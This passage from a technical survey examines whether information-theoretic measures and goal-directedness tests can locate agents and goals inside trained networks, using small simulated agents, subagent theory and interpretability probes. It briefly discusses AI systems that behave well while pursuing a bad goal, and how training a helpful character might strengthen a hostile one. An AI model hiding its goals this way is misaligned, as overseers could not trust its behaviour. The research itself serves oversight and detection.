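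Even with unlimited data, closure conflicts with taking in information, which is part of what makes a policy an agent. A deterministic policy computes its next internal state from its current state and the latest observation. If S is the policy's whole internal state and its activations take finitely many values, nC equals H(S′ | S), the uncertainty about the next internal state given the current one. Every surprising observation that the policy stores therefore makes it less closed, and a policy that ignored its observations would be perfectly closed.

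The measure A works better for such policies. If a policy stores the location of a key that is no longer visible, and nothing else in the recorded surroundings reveals that location, the stored information contributes to A. But an object's location is usually still part of the environment's state, so the contribution disappears if the analyst records the full state of the game, including the key.

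In a text-generating transformer, it disappears completely. Let S be any set of activations at the current token, S′ the same activations at the next token, and E everything else, including the text so far. The text determines all the activations, so S adds nothing once E is known:

A = I(S; S′ | E) = 0

This holds for every part of every such model, trained or random. NTIC then equals A*, so it no longer distinguishes modelling the surroundings from simple self-prediction.

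The analyst could instead count the text as part of the candidate, which makes sense if the model works out its goal again from the text at each step. As long as the whole text fits in the context window, each state then contains the previous one, and A* is at least the entropy of the text so far. A* then grows with every unpredictable word, but it would also grow for a text file to which someone kept adding random words.

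## Tests on small simulated agents whose wiring is known

Small simulated agents are the fairest test of these measures because the experimenter sets the task and knows every connection. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami used such agents, with evolved digital brains, to count how often transfer entropy wrongly indicated that one unit influenced another. The units are usually on or off, so information values are finite and can be calculated without choosing bins. If a measure fails under these conditions, it is unlikely to do better in large networks.

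### Ninety-seven agents that solve the same task

*Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) made the broadest comparison. Simulated evolution set each agent's connections and each unit's logic rule. The agents had four or five sensors, up to four hidden units and three motor units, and they had to follow a path on which symbols marked the left and right turns. In the easiest version, each symbol always meant the same turn. In two harder versions, the meanings changed at random between trials, so agents could do better by working out the current meaning and remembering it.

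Albantakis ran evolution 50 times for each version. All 50 final agents completed every path in the easy version, and 31 and 16 did so in the two harder ones. The wiring of these 97 agents differed. In some, information passed only one way between different units, while others had loops, and both kinds evolved in every version. Among agents that solved the same version, a measure that reflects the task should therefore give similar scores, while one that reflects internal structure should vary.

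Albantakis calculated A, a measure from the theory of individuality, using the last four sensor states in place of the surroundings. A was therefore the uncertainty about an agent's hidden and motor units that remained once those sensor states were known. It was close to zero in the easy version of the task and about 1 bit in both harder versions, with little variation between agents. We would expect 1 bit from an agent that remembers which of two symbols means "left", if its recent sensor states don't reveal the answer. So A detected the memory without labels, but it didn't show where or how the agent stored it. Albantakis points out that the bit might disappear if the calculation included more past sensor states, because the agent originally got the information from its sensors.

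Other measures based on recorded activity were less useful. A\*, the information an agent's current state carries about its next one, had a correlation of 0.99 with the entropy of the agent's activity, so it mostly measured how varied that activity was. Non-trivial informational closure, which is meant to detect modelling of the environment, hardly differed between the versions, even though only the harder ones rewarded remembering a rule about the environment. The mutual information between sensors and motors was lowest in one of the harder versions, which makes sense because memory weakens the link between what an agent has just sensed and what it does next.

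The results changed when Albantakis set the units at random instead of recording their normal activity. The interventional version of A varied widely among agents that had solved the same task. So did a measure of how far the direct causes of an agent's movements lay in its hidden units rather than its sensors. This measure did not correlate with any of the other proposed measures of autonomy. Albantakis also measured dynamical complexity by how hard it was to compress a record of the agent's activity. The ranking of the three versions on this measure reversed when she used activity that followed an intervention.

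Albantakis concludes that internal structure matters for autonomy, so two agents with the same behaviour can differ in autonomy. She therefore prefers measures based on interventions. Such measures suit a search for agent-like structure, since a look-up table can match an agent's behaviour. But their scores are harder to check than a claim that an agent needs memory, which can be checked against the task. The wiring diagram doesn't show which of two successful agents is more autonomous.

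### Integrated information and what it costs

Integrated information, written Φ, measures how much the parts of a system constrain one another beyond what each part does on its own. It comes from integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi proposed as a theory of consciousness, but many researchers use it simply as a measure of complexity. There are several versions. Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011), in *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats*, used one that is close to

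Φ = Σ H(part now | part next) − H(whole now | whole next)

Each term is the uncertainty about the current state given the next state. The sum runs over the parts of one division of the system. The method chooses the division with the weakest informational link between its parts, after adjusting for their sizes.

Suppose two units hold random bits and swap them at every step. A unit's next value gives no information about its current one, so each unit contributes 1 bit of uncertainty. The pair's next state fully determines its current state, leaving no uncertainty for the whole, so Φ = 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 bits. If each unit keeps its own bit instead, Φ is zero. Φ fails this non-agent control because it is positive for the swapping pair, which pursues no goal.

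Φ is still attractive for locating agents because it can be used to select a set of units. The main complex is the subset with the highest Φ, and some researchers treat its edge as the boundary of an autonomous system. Finding it means searching every division of every subset, or about 27.6 million divisions for twelve units. Edlund and colleagues calculated Φ for networks of up to 18 units.

To calculate later versions of Φ, researchers set the system's state by intervention and examine what each combination of units reveals about past and future states. These versions are always zero for a system whose units connect only one way.

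### Does integrated information rise with success?

Edlund and colleagues evolved agents with six sensors, two motor units and four internal units to cross a maze of walls with one door in each. A signal inside each door showed the direction of the next one but vanished when the agent left the doorway, so the agent had to remember it to do well. After 64 separate evolutionary runs, the Φ of the main complex had a rank correlation of 0.937 with fitness, compared with 0.335 to 0.784 for the other five measures.

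This is a strong result, but agents can succeed without a high Φ. Among Albantakis's 97 agents, those without loops between units had a Φ of zero and still completed every path. *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change* (2015) also started with agents that had adapted perfectly to a task, some with a positive Φ and some with a Φ of zero. Albantakis and Tononi explain there that a high Φ is usually an advantage because an integrated network can fit more mechanisms into the same number of units and connections. *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats* reports that Φ rose more in environments that required more memory and internal computation.

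Simulated agents on a racetrack show a more serious problem. Langer and Ay (2021), in *How Morphological Computation shapes Integrated Information in Embodied Agents*, gave each agent two sensors, two controller units and two motor units, and calculated strategies for avoiding the walls over the next two moves. They varied the length of the sensors to change how much the agents could perceive. They measured Φ as the information that passed between the two controller units in both directions, given the sensor states (a conditional transfer entropy).

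Langer (2024), in *Information Integration in Embodied Systems*, scored these agents with twelve measures that together traced the information flowing between sensors, controller, motors and surroundings. Φ was highest in the agents with the shortest sensors and fell as the sensors got longer. The agents with the shortest sensors had to react to a wall immediately, so their sensors drove their motors directly and the controller had almost no effect on their movements. Φ showed the same trend in agents whose controller had no connection to the motors, where it was measuring activity that could not influence behaviour.

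Langer's remedy is to multiply Φ by the information flowing from the sensors to the controller and by that flowing from the controller to the motors. The product is zero if any of the three is zero, so a disconnected controller scores zero. In the fully connected agents, the product followed a similar curve to the advantage they gained from their controller, although the controller raised their chance of avoiding the wall by only a few in 100,000. The remedy also requires someone to specify which units are sensors, controller and motors, which is part of what a search for an unknown agent has to find.

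In *Outsourcing Control requires Control Complexity* (2022), Langer and Ay let the agents learn while they drove. Agents that had to learn a model of their surroundings began with a high Φ, which fell in those that succeeded and stayed high in those that did less well. Agents whose controller units could not exchange information barely learned, so integration was useful during learning. But late in training, a high Φ was a sign of difficulty, the opposite of the maze result. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different formulas and compared agents at different stages. Together, they mean that a high Φ in a trained network could indicate either a capable agent or one that has not yet learned its task.

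### Does it find the right boundary?

Edlund and colleagues could compare the main complex with the units an agent actually used. In their best agent, ablation showed that only one of the four internal units affected performance, the one that remembered the door signal. Across their agents, however, the main complex usually contained only sensors and motor units, and only occasionally included a memory unit that the agent relied on. So the boundary found using the measure that best predicted fitness usually excluded the memory.

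Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020), in *A macro agent and its actions*, tested whether Φ is higher for a coarse description of an agent than for a detailed one. Their agent had to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others, and did so correctly 97.7 percent of the time. They built it from 72 logic gates, 43 of which formed three larger hidden elements that updated once every four steps. In the state they analysed, Φ was 0.213 for the three elements and 0.032 for the 43 gates. Cutting the weakest connection directly affected only two gates but disrupted the larger elements more widely.

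Φ was therefore higher at the level at which the designers had described the agent than at the detailed level. However, they had built the first level into the network, and they compared only these two. They could not search every smaller group of gates or intermediate level, and they acknowledge that some might have a higher Φ. The boundary also excluded the sensors and motors, which connect to the hidden elements in only one direction, so the agent that Φ picks out here can neither sense nor act by itself.

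Another of their methods, which needed less guidance, traced the causes of one movement backwards through the gates, step by step. The causal contributions peaked every four steps at the outputs of the three hidden elements, which matched the design. Such a trace could suggest which coarse descriptions to test, although it starts from a known action by a known agent.

Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia (2018), in *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*, expected the boundary to move. Their model has one sensor unit, one motor unit and one unit for the environment, connected in a loop, with an extra connection from the motor back to the sensor. When the extra connection was weak, the whole loop had the highest Φ. When it was strong, the sensor and motor alone did. At a strength of about 1.1, the answer changed with the state of the system. Aguilera and colleagues propose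 that an agent is a system whose boundary shifts like this as it couples to its surroundings and decouples from them. If D is the Φ of the sensor and motor minus the Φ of the whole loop, their agency score is

average of |D| − |average of D|

If D is always 0.1, the score is zero. If D is 0.1 half the time and −0.1 the other half, the score is 0.1.

The connections in this first model were set by hand and served no task, yet the score was positive near 1.1, so a system doesn't need a goal to score as an agent. In a second experiment, evolution tuned similar agents to stay in whichever of two squares was lit while the light moved at random. Most of the 20 best agents scored zero except when the strength of the connection to the environment was about 1, where Aguilera and colleagues suspect that the task was possible but not trivial. The score therefore did not identify most of the agents that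 were best at the task.

### A necessary condition for agency

A condition that every agent must meet could still be useful, because it would rule out some candidates. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, propose one based on how a system transforms its inputs. Class I systems respond to the current input and have no memory. Class II systems have memory but follow a fixed rule. In Class III systems, the rule itself changes with the system's own past outputs:

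- output now = Tₜ(input now) + noise
- Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, output now)

Here Tₜ is the current rule and G determines how it changes. Kagan and colleagues hold that being in Class III is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be an agent.

The simulations covered one system of each class: a thermostatic switch, a memristor (a component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it) and a memristor that also adjusts its own sensitivity. In plots of output against input as the input rose and fell, the switch traced fixed lines, the ordinary memristor traced a fixed loop, and the adaptive memristor traced a loop that drifted. The delay between input and output was zero for the switch, constant for the ordinary memristor and growing for the adaptive one.

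These tests separated the three systems correctly, but none of the systems was an agent or a trained network. The line between Class II and Class III also depends on how the system is described. The adaptive memristor's sensitivity follows fixed equations, so we can count it as part of the internal state and place the whole device in Class II. The same applies to a recurrent network with fixed weights, although Kagan and colleagues list recurrent networks as Class III. Without a rule for separating the state from the transformation, the condition can't reliably exclude a candidate subsystem.

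### The results together

| System | Measure | What was known | What the measure got right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path followers (Albantakis) | A, given recent sensor states | Which versions rewarded memory | Right: about 1 bit with memory, about 0 without |
| Path followers (Albantakis) | Non-trivial closure | Which versions rewarded memory | Missed the difference |
| Path followers (Albantakis) | Φ | All 97 agents succeeded | Zero for successful agents without loops between units |
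| Maze agents (Edlund and colleagues) | Φ of the main complex | Fitness, and which unit the best agent used as memory | Tracked fitness, but the complex usually left out memory |
| Racetrack agents (Langer) | Φ of the controller | Whether the controller affected movement | Wrong: highest where it had almost no effect |
| Block catcher (Albantakis and colleagues) | Φ at two levels of detail | The coarse design | Preferred the coarse level, with other levels untested |
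| Light seekers (Aguilera and colleagues) | Shifts in the Φ boundary | How well the agents did | Zero for most of the best agents at most settings |
| Simulated circuits (Kagan and colleagues) | Tests of memory and adaptation | How each circuit worked | Right for all three, but none was an agent |

### From a dozen units to a large network

The failures in the table carry over to large networks better than the successes do. A single disconnected controller with a high Φ shows that a high Φ does not imply control over behaviour, and adding units does not change that. The correlation between Φ and fitness may depend on the agents being small. If integration helps because it fits more mechanisms into a few units, it would help less in a network with thousands of spare units.

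Trained networks also differ from Albantakis's agents in how their wiring is set. Evolution could give the agents loops or leave them out, so whether an agent had loops was evidence of how it worked. In most trained networks, engineers decide in advance whether there will be loops. The later versions of Φ are zero for every purely feed-forward network, whatever its weights, even if it plays Go at a superhuman level. Albantakis's simplest structural measure, the size of the largest group of units that can all reach one another, is always at its maximum in a fully connected recurrent layer, because the group includes every unit.

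The exact calculations cannot be done on trained networks. Even for the block catcher's 43 gates, the designers could calculate Φ only by using their knowledge of how they had built the agent, and nobody has such knowledge of a trained network.

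## Whether an information measure can detect a goal

The tests on small agents show that the measures often go wrong. To see why, it helps to write out the argument for using them on a trained network:

1. Agents leave an informational signature, such as a flow of information from sensors to actions or a state that predicts its own future.
2. Few non-agents leave the same signature.
3. Researchers can estimate it from a network's activations.
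4. A part of the network with a high score is therefore probably an agent.

### Do agents leave a signature?

An agent's outputs have to depend on what it senses whenever different situations call for different actions. This dependence should be detectable in most agents, at least if someone records them in enough different situations.

But a low score doesn't rule out an agent, because some agents lack the traces that these measures detect. A controller that brings a room to the same temperature from any starting point has no effective information, successful agents without loops between units have a Φ of zero, and a goal fixed by training has no entropy.

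### Do non-agents leave it too?

Detecting a goal is the weakest step. *Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013) argues that a system with a Markov blanket will appear to maintain itself actively if its long-run averages converge. But Friston also expects this to apply to almost all such systems in the real world, so apparent self-maintenance cannot pick out agents. *The Markov blankets of life* distinguishes "mere" active inference from an adaptive kind, and argues that only the adaptive kind makes a system autonomous.

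Friston wrote that a candle flame cannot have a Markov blanket, because the gas streaming off its surface destroys any pattern of interactions almost at once. Beck and Ramstead disagree. Their definition allows a blanket to move, and they place the boundary of a flame travelling along a fuse where the temperature reaches ignition. They add that fixed boundaries are too permissive, since any segment of the fuse would count as an object. Neither a flame nor a segment of fuse pursues a goal, so both definitions admit things without goals.

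A thermostat responds to the room and the room responds to the heater, so a measure of information flow would correctly detect a loop. The loop is evidence of a goal only if the thermostat selects its outputs because of where they lead. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) suggests checking whether the thermostat would behave differently if its outputs had different effects. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, but a recording made before the swap would not reveal this. The paper concludes that the thermostat alone is not an agent, although the thermostat together with the people who designed it is.

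A look-up table can match a planner's action in every situation, so any measure that uses only observations and actions gives the two the same score. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, describe a system either as a device, by its input-output mapping, or as an agent, by the function it optimises. They use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each description is. The calculation uses only behaviour, so a table that copies a planner perfectly would get the same probability of being an agent as the planner.

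Measures of internal activity can distinguish the table from the planner, but they may give the table the higher score. The table needs the whole history of observations as an address to find the right entry. If each observation is a fair coin flip, the address holds 29 bits after 29 steps, and the next address contains all of them. The table's state therefore carries 29 bits about its next state, while the state of a planner that has to remember only one yes-or-no fact carries 1 bit.

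**A fictional character's goal.** Suppose a language model writes a story about a thief who wants either a ring or a map, each equally likely, and who takes the desired object at the end. If the model's activations encode the thief's choice, they share 1 bit of information with the ending. Then suppose a user tells the same model to order either a ring or a map from a shop, again equally likely. If the activations encode the user's choice in the same way, they share 1 bit with the final command. The activations and text in the two cases can be identical except for the names of the states.

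The difference is what happens after the model writes something. A real shop can run out of maps, and the model would then have to respond, whereas in the story the model also writes what the shopkeeper does. A measure would have to include the outside world to detect this difference. The problem is probably common, because language models learn from text by many people with many aims. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) treats each author in the training data as an agent whose text the model learns to imitate.

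### From a high score to an agent

The signature is hard to estimate from activations for the reasons already given, including the choice of bins and the number of candidate subsystems. Beck and Ramstead add that detecting Markov blankets is NP-hard even when the blankets don't move, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

Even with perfect estimates, most candidates that score high on an information measure could be non-agents, because agents may be rare. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is an agent, and 90 percent of agents and 1 percent of non-agents score high. Among 1,000 candidates, about 0.9 agents and 10 non-agents would score high on average, so only about 8 percent of the high scorers would be agents. A real network has vastly more candidates, and presumably nearly all of them are not agents. A measure would need a false-alarm rate far below 1 percent to be useful in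 a blind search.

### Why the score does not reveal the goal

Mutual information has a further limit that no amount of data can remove. It depends on how probable the states are, and not on what they are. Suppose we rename the states of X and Y with one-to-one functions f and g, so that X′ = f(X) and Y′ = g(Y). Each renamed pair is exactly as probable as the original pair:

p′(f(x), g(y)) = p(x, y)

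The entropy of the renamed pair is therefore a sum of the same terms:

H(X′, Y′) = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(x, y) = H(X, Y)

The same holds for X alone and Y alone, so I(X′; Y′) = I(X; Y). It also holds for any number of variables. Renaming therefore doesn't change conditional mutual information, transfer entropy, predictive information, leakage across a Markov blanket or the measures of individuality, which are all sums and differences of entropies. It doesn't change effective information either, because equally likely states remain equally likely under new names.

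Suppose a room can be in state A or state B. At each step, a controller reads the state and either keeps it or switches it. A random disturbance then has a 10% chance of flipping the state. One version of the controller seeks A, and another seeks B.

| | Seeks A | Seeks B |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the room alone in | A | B |
| Switches the room in | B | A |
| Share of time in A | 90% | 10% |
| Entropy of the room's state | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |
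| Mutual information of state and action | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Mutual information of state and next state | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Swapping the names A and B turns one system into the other, so every measure in the proof gives both the same score. The usual estimators of mutual information have the same problem. For example, reversing the sign of a unit's activation does not change the Gaussian estimate, which depends only on the square of the correlation.

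An analyst could still notice in the raw data that the first room is usually in A. But a system's most common state isn't necessarily a goal, since a ball in a bowl spends most of its time at the bottom without having one.

### Could it still reveal that there is a goal?

For some purposes, knowing that a goal exists would be enough. Biehl, for example, places no restriction on what an agent's goal may be. Renaming A and B does not remove the controller's goal, so the proof alone doesn't rule out a score that detects whether a goal exists.

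The adjustable thermostat described earlier suggests that current measures can't detect a goal either. The thermostat and a screen that displays the number on the dial differ only in the names of their states, so any measure that ignores names must give them the same score, although only the thermostat has a goal.

Recording more variables, such as the heater's state, could reveal a feedback loop in the thermostat that the screen lacks. But a system can have a feedback loop without having a goal. For example, a microphone too close to its loudspeaker forms a loop that produces an unwanted howl.

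The measures are better suited to ruling candidates out than to confirming that they have goals. If an experimenter sets a candidate's units to every possible combination of values and nothing outside the candidate changes, it isn't pursuing a goal outside itself. Zero mutual information in a recording made without intervention is weaker evidence, because a candidate can affect an outcome through an XOR with another variable and still have zero mutual information with that outcome.

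### Testing whether a system responds to consequences

Some definitions of an agent include goals from the start. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. They give every variable V a second variable, M(V), for the rule that determines how V depends on its causes. If D is a mouse's choice of direction, M(D) is its decision rule. The first thing to check is whether the decision rule responds to a change in the rule for some outcome W:

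P(M(D) | do(M(W) = m)) ≠ P(M(D) | do(M(W) = m′))

Here "do" means that an experimenter sets the rule and all other rules stay fixed. W counts as a goal if the response meets two conditions. It must remain when W no longer affects anything else, which excludes outcomes that are only a means to something else. It must also vanish when D no longer affects anything, which excludes responses unrelated to what the decision achieves.

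In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7

| Situation | Chance if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left |
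|---|---|---|
| p = 0.75, q = 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Cheese usually on the left (q = 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Ice usually reverses the move (p = 0.25) | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A mouse that has time to learn about each change and then chooses left is responding to consequences. If its position stopped affecting whether it got the cheese, it would no longer care about the ice, so its position is only a means to the cheese. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not responding to consequences, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

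Most reinforcement-learning policies also fail the test once training ends. Their weights are fixed, so they keep acting the same way when the effects of their actions change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the policy together with its training process as an agent, but usually not the trained policy alone. This makes it harder to find an agent inside a finished network, because the process that responded to consequences is no longer running. A network that could learn about the change from its current inputs might still pass, but so might a look-up table with entries for those inputs.

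The number of agents the method finds also depends on which variables the analyst includes. In an actor-critic system, the actor chooses actions and the critic predicts the reward for each. The method finds two agents in a detailed model of this system but only one in a model with fewer variables. In the detailed model, the actor counts as an agent because it selects actions for which the critic predicts high reward, and the critic counts as one because it adjusts its predictions to make them accurate. The method also wrongly merges a human and a robot that share a goal into a single agent. Its guarantee of correctness doesn't cover such cases and assumes that agents respond optimally to every change.

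### Testing whether a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well a goal predicts what a system does. Their measure is maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It starts with a utility function U, which assigns a value to each outcome, and a family of model policies that pursue U with different degrees of competence. Each model policy is as random as it can be for its level of success. For a single decision d in situation s, it has the form

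π_β(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β E[U | d′, s])

The sum runs over all available actions d′. At β = 0 the policy is random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. With k available actions, the score compares the best-fitting model policy with random choice:

MEG = max over β of E[log₂ π_β(d | s) − log₂(1/k)]

The measure averages over what the real system does and, for a series of decisions, adds up the terms. In the paper's example, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse can see the cheese and moves towards it 80 percent of the time, as does the best-fitting model policy. The score is 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 1 = 0.28 bits, compared with 1 bit for a mouse that always moves towards the cheese.

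The mutual information between the cheese's position and the mouse's movement is also 0.28 bits here. If a pane of glass kept the mouse from the cheese and the mouse moved as before, the mutual information would still be 0.28 bits, but MEG would fall to zero because no movement would get the cheese. Unlike mutual information, MEG depends on what actions can achieve as well as what they respond to.

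A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 percent of the time also has a MEG of 0.28 bits, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the score could instead be defined as negative for any policy that does worse than random. With this change, MEG would distinguish the controller that seeks A from the one that seeks B.

If nobody knows the goal, a neural network can search for the utility function with the highest score. In a test of this method in a small grid world, the policy had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. As the goal widened from one square to four, the best policy's score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because doing well on an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal explained its behaviour better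 than the real one.

MEG also depends on the kind of mistakes a system makes. A policy that acted at random a tenth of the time scored only 2.4 for the true reward but 26.1 for the best-fitting utility function. This is likely because random moves beside a cliff can lose a lot of reward, and the model policies for the true reward rarely make such mistakes.

The choice of outcomes matters even more. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if its own actions count as the outcome, so MacDermott and colleagues warn against scoring a language model on the text it writes. They hope to apply MEG to a network's hidden states in future work.

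Both definitions need more than the activations:

| | Information measures | Discovering Agents | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the analyst chooses | Variables and time step | Variables and the rules that govern them | Decisions and possible goals |
| What the analyst must be able to do | Record activity or set states | Change the effects of actions and let the system adapt | Run other policies in the environment |
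| What the result reveals about the goal | Nothing | Which outcome the system adapts to | Which utility function predicts its actions best |

### The case that goals are in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a chosen model fits a system, rather than a property of the system.

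Rajcic and Søgaard also object to MEG using the example of a maze with no cheese. Every policy is equally good there, so searching looks the same as wandering at random. They argue that the resulting MEG of zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in that maze. This objection is not very damaging, because MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as evidence and accept that a lack of evidence doesn't show a lack of goals.

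Their point about precision is stronger. A mouse might want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its behaviour may fit all three. The cliff experiment is a real example, since the policy's behaviour fitted a narrower goal better than the one it was optimal for. They also describe two mice whose best moves depend on each other's. Game theory can handle such cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

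A goal is also hard to detect by looking inside the system, because different systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, and part of the goal may lie outside the system. A mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow does not need to represent cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite a study in which mouse neurons tracked progress through a task rather than a particular goal.

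One test of the internal approach used up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two classification tasks. Probes applied to the raw weights could not identify which task a network had learned. This is weak evidence against finding goals in activations. Weights are much harder to read in a network with hidden units, because reordering the units changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. Researchers have also found goals in activations, such as the next sub-task in a coding model.

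Researchers still have good reason to look inside a network. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems become more capable, because behaving well can also serve a bad goal. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and use them in suitable settings. Once an analyst fixes the environment, the decisions and the possible goals, MEG has a definite value that others can check. Choosing these is subjective, and information measures also require a choice of variables.

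### Dividing a network into subagents

A trained network might also pursue several goals at once. Lee and colleagues treat an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, in which the outcomes it favours are more probable. Subagents P₁, …, Pₙ with weights β₁, …, βₙ that add up to 1 combine into a larger agent P:

P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This P has the smallest weighted total of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences from the subagents. The KL divergence of P from Q measures how different they are:

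KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(o) log₂ (P(o) / Q(o))

A subagent values each outcome at log Pᵢ(o), so by joining the group it gains

Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ)

For example, suppose two subagents both give outcome 1 a probability of 80 percent. The first gives outcome 2 a probability of 19.9 percent and outcome 3 a probability of 0.1 percent, and the second swaps those two probabilities. With equal weights, the combined agent gives outcome 1 a probability of 96.6 percent and the others 1.7 percent each. Each subagent gains 0.73 − 0.25 − 0.27 = 0.21 bits, because outcome 1, which both favour, has become more likely.

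Lee and colleagues prove that all the subagents can gain in this way only if there are at least three outcomes. They also prove that any distribution in which every outcome is possible can be split into any number of different subagents. For example, a fair coin is an equal combination of a subagent that favours heads 80 to 20 and one that favours tails 80 to 20. Finding such a split is therefore no evidence that a network contains agents. Requiring every subagent to gain excludes the coin, but not a loaded three-sided die with the probabilities in the example above.

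The theory also suggests why training a model to play a helpful character might strengthen a hostile one. If the helpful subagent gains weight while the model's overall behaviour stays nearly the same, under certain conditions an opposing subagent must gain weight too. Lee and colleagues proved all these results mathematically but did not test them on a trained network. They caution that the subagents need not correspond to any circuit or character that researchers could identify inside a network.

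## Comparison with interpretability probes and interventions

Unlike users of information measures, interpretability researchers usually start from a guess about what a network represents, such as that it stores the moves it is about to make. They test this guess by training probes to read the supposed plan from the network's activations, and by changing the activations to see whether the behaviour changes too. They have located plans and goals in several trained networks this way. Probes also have pitfalls, which information theory helps to explain.

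### Training and testing a probe

To train a linear probe, a researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activations h for each one, and labels each input with the property of interest. The probe gives every possible label a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations, and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(label | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Training adjusts the weights A and b until the correct labels get high probabilities, without changing the network. The probe's accuracy on new inputs shows how easily it can read the property from the activations.

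A probe can also score well because it has learned the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) checked for this using ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe could succeed only by recognising words and memorising their labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

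| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe was only slightly more accurate than the linear one on the real task but much better at memorising, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second.

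The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as the standard check, and takes a high value to mean that the activations encode the property. This interpretation is reasonable, but a high value does not show whether the network uses the property.

### No layer holds more than the input

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, disagree with the preference for simple probes. They treat a probe as a way to estimate the mutual information between a label T and the activations R. If the probe gives the correct label a probability q, then

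I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − average of log₂(1/q)

Suppose the label is equally likely to be yes or no, and the probe always gives the correct answer a probability of 90 percent. The activations then carry at least 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 bits of information about the label. A more accurate probe brings this bound closer to the true value, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best probe available, however complex it is.

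But the same reasoning casts doubt on the whole exercise. If S is the input, the network computes R from S, so R adds nothing once S is known:

H(T | S) = H(T | S, R) ≤ H(T | R)

No layer R can hold more information about a label T than the input S does, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). In theory, the activations of BERT, an early language model, hold exactly as much information as the sentence, because two different sentences almost never produce the same activations. In practice, BERT's activations gave higher estimates of information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages, compared with a representation that ignored context.

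If a game has no randomness and a policy always takes its top-rated action, the opening position determines every later move. The position therefore contains the whole plan, in the sense of mutual information, before the network has computed anything, so planning can only make that information easier to read.

### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure ease of reading by limiting the reader. Let V be a set of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty about Y is whatever the best of these predictors leaves, and usable information, or V-information, is the reduction that X makes possible:

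- H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of log₂(1 / f(y | x)) for any predictor f in V
- I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the corresponding uncertainty when the predictors are not given X. If V includes every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has high mutual information with the sender's plans but gives almost no usable information to a reader who can't break the code.

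Two fair coins and their XOR show the same effect. A linear probe on both coins can do no better than guess their XOR, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, although the mutual information is 1 bit. If a hidden unit computes the XOR, the usable information for a linear probe on that unit is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Computation can therefore increase usable information, although processing data can never increase mutual information.

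Usable information also avoids the problem of scores that stay the same when states are renamed. The two coins describe the same four states as one coin and the XOR, but a linear probe can read the XOR only from the second description. Linear probes are a sensible choice because each unit in the next layer also first computes a weighted sum of its inputs. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) similarly presents usable information as a measure of what downstream models can use.

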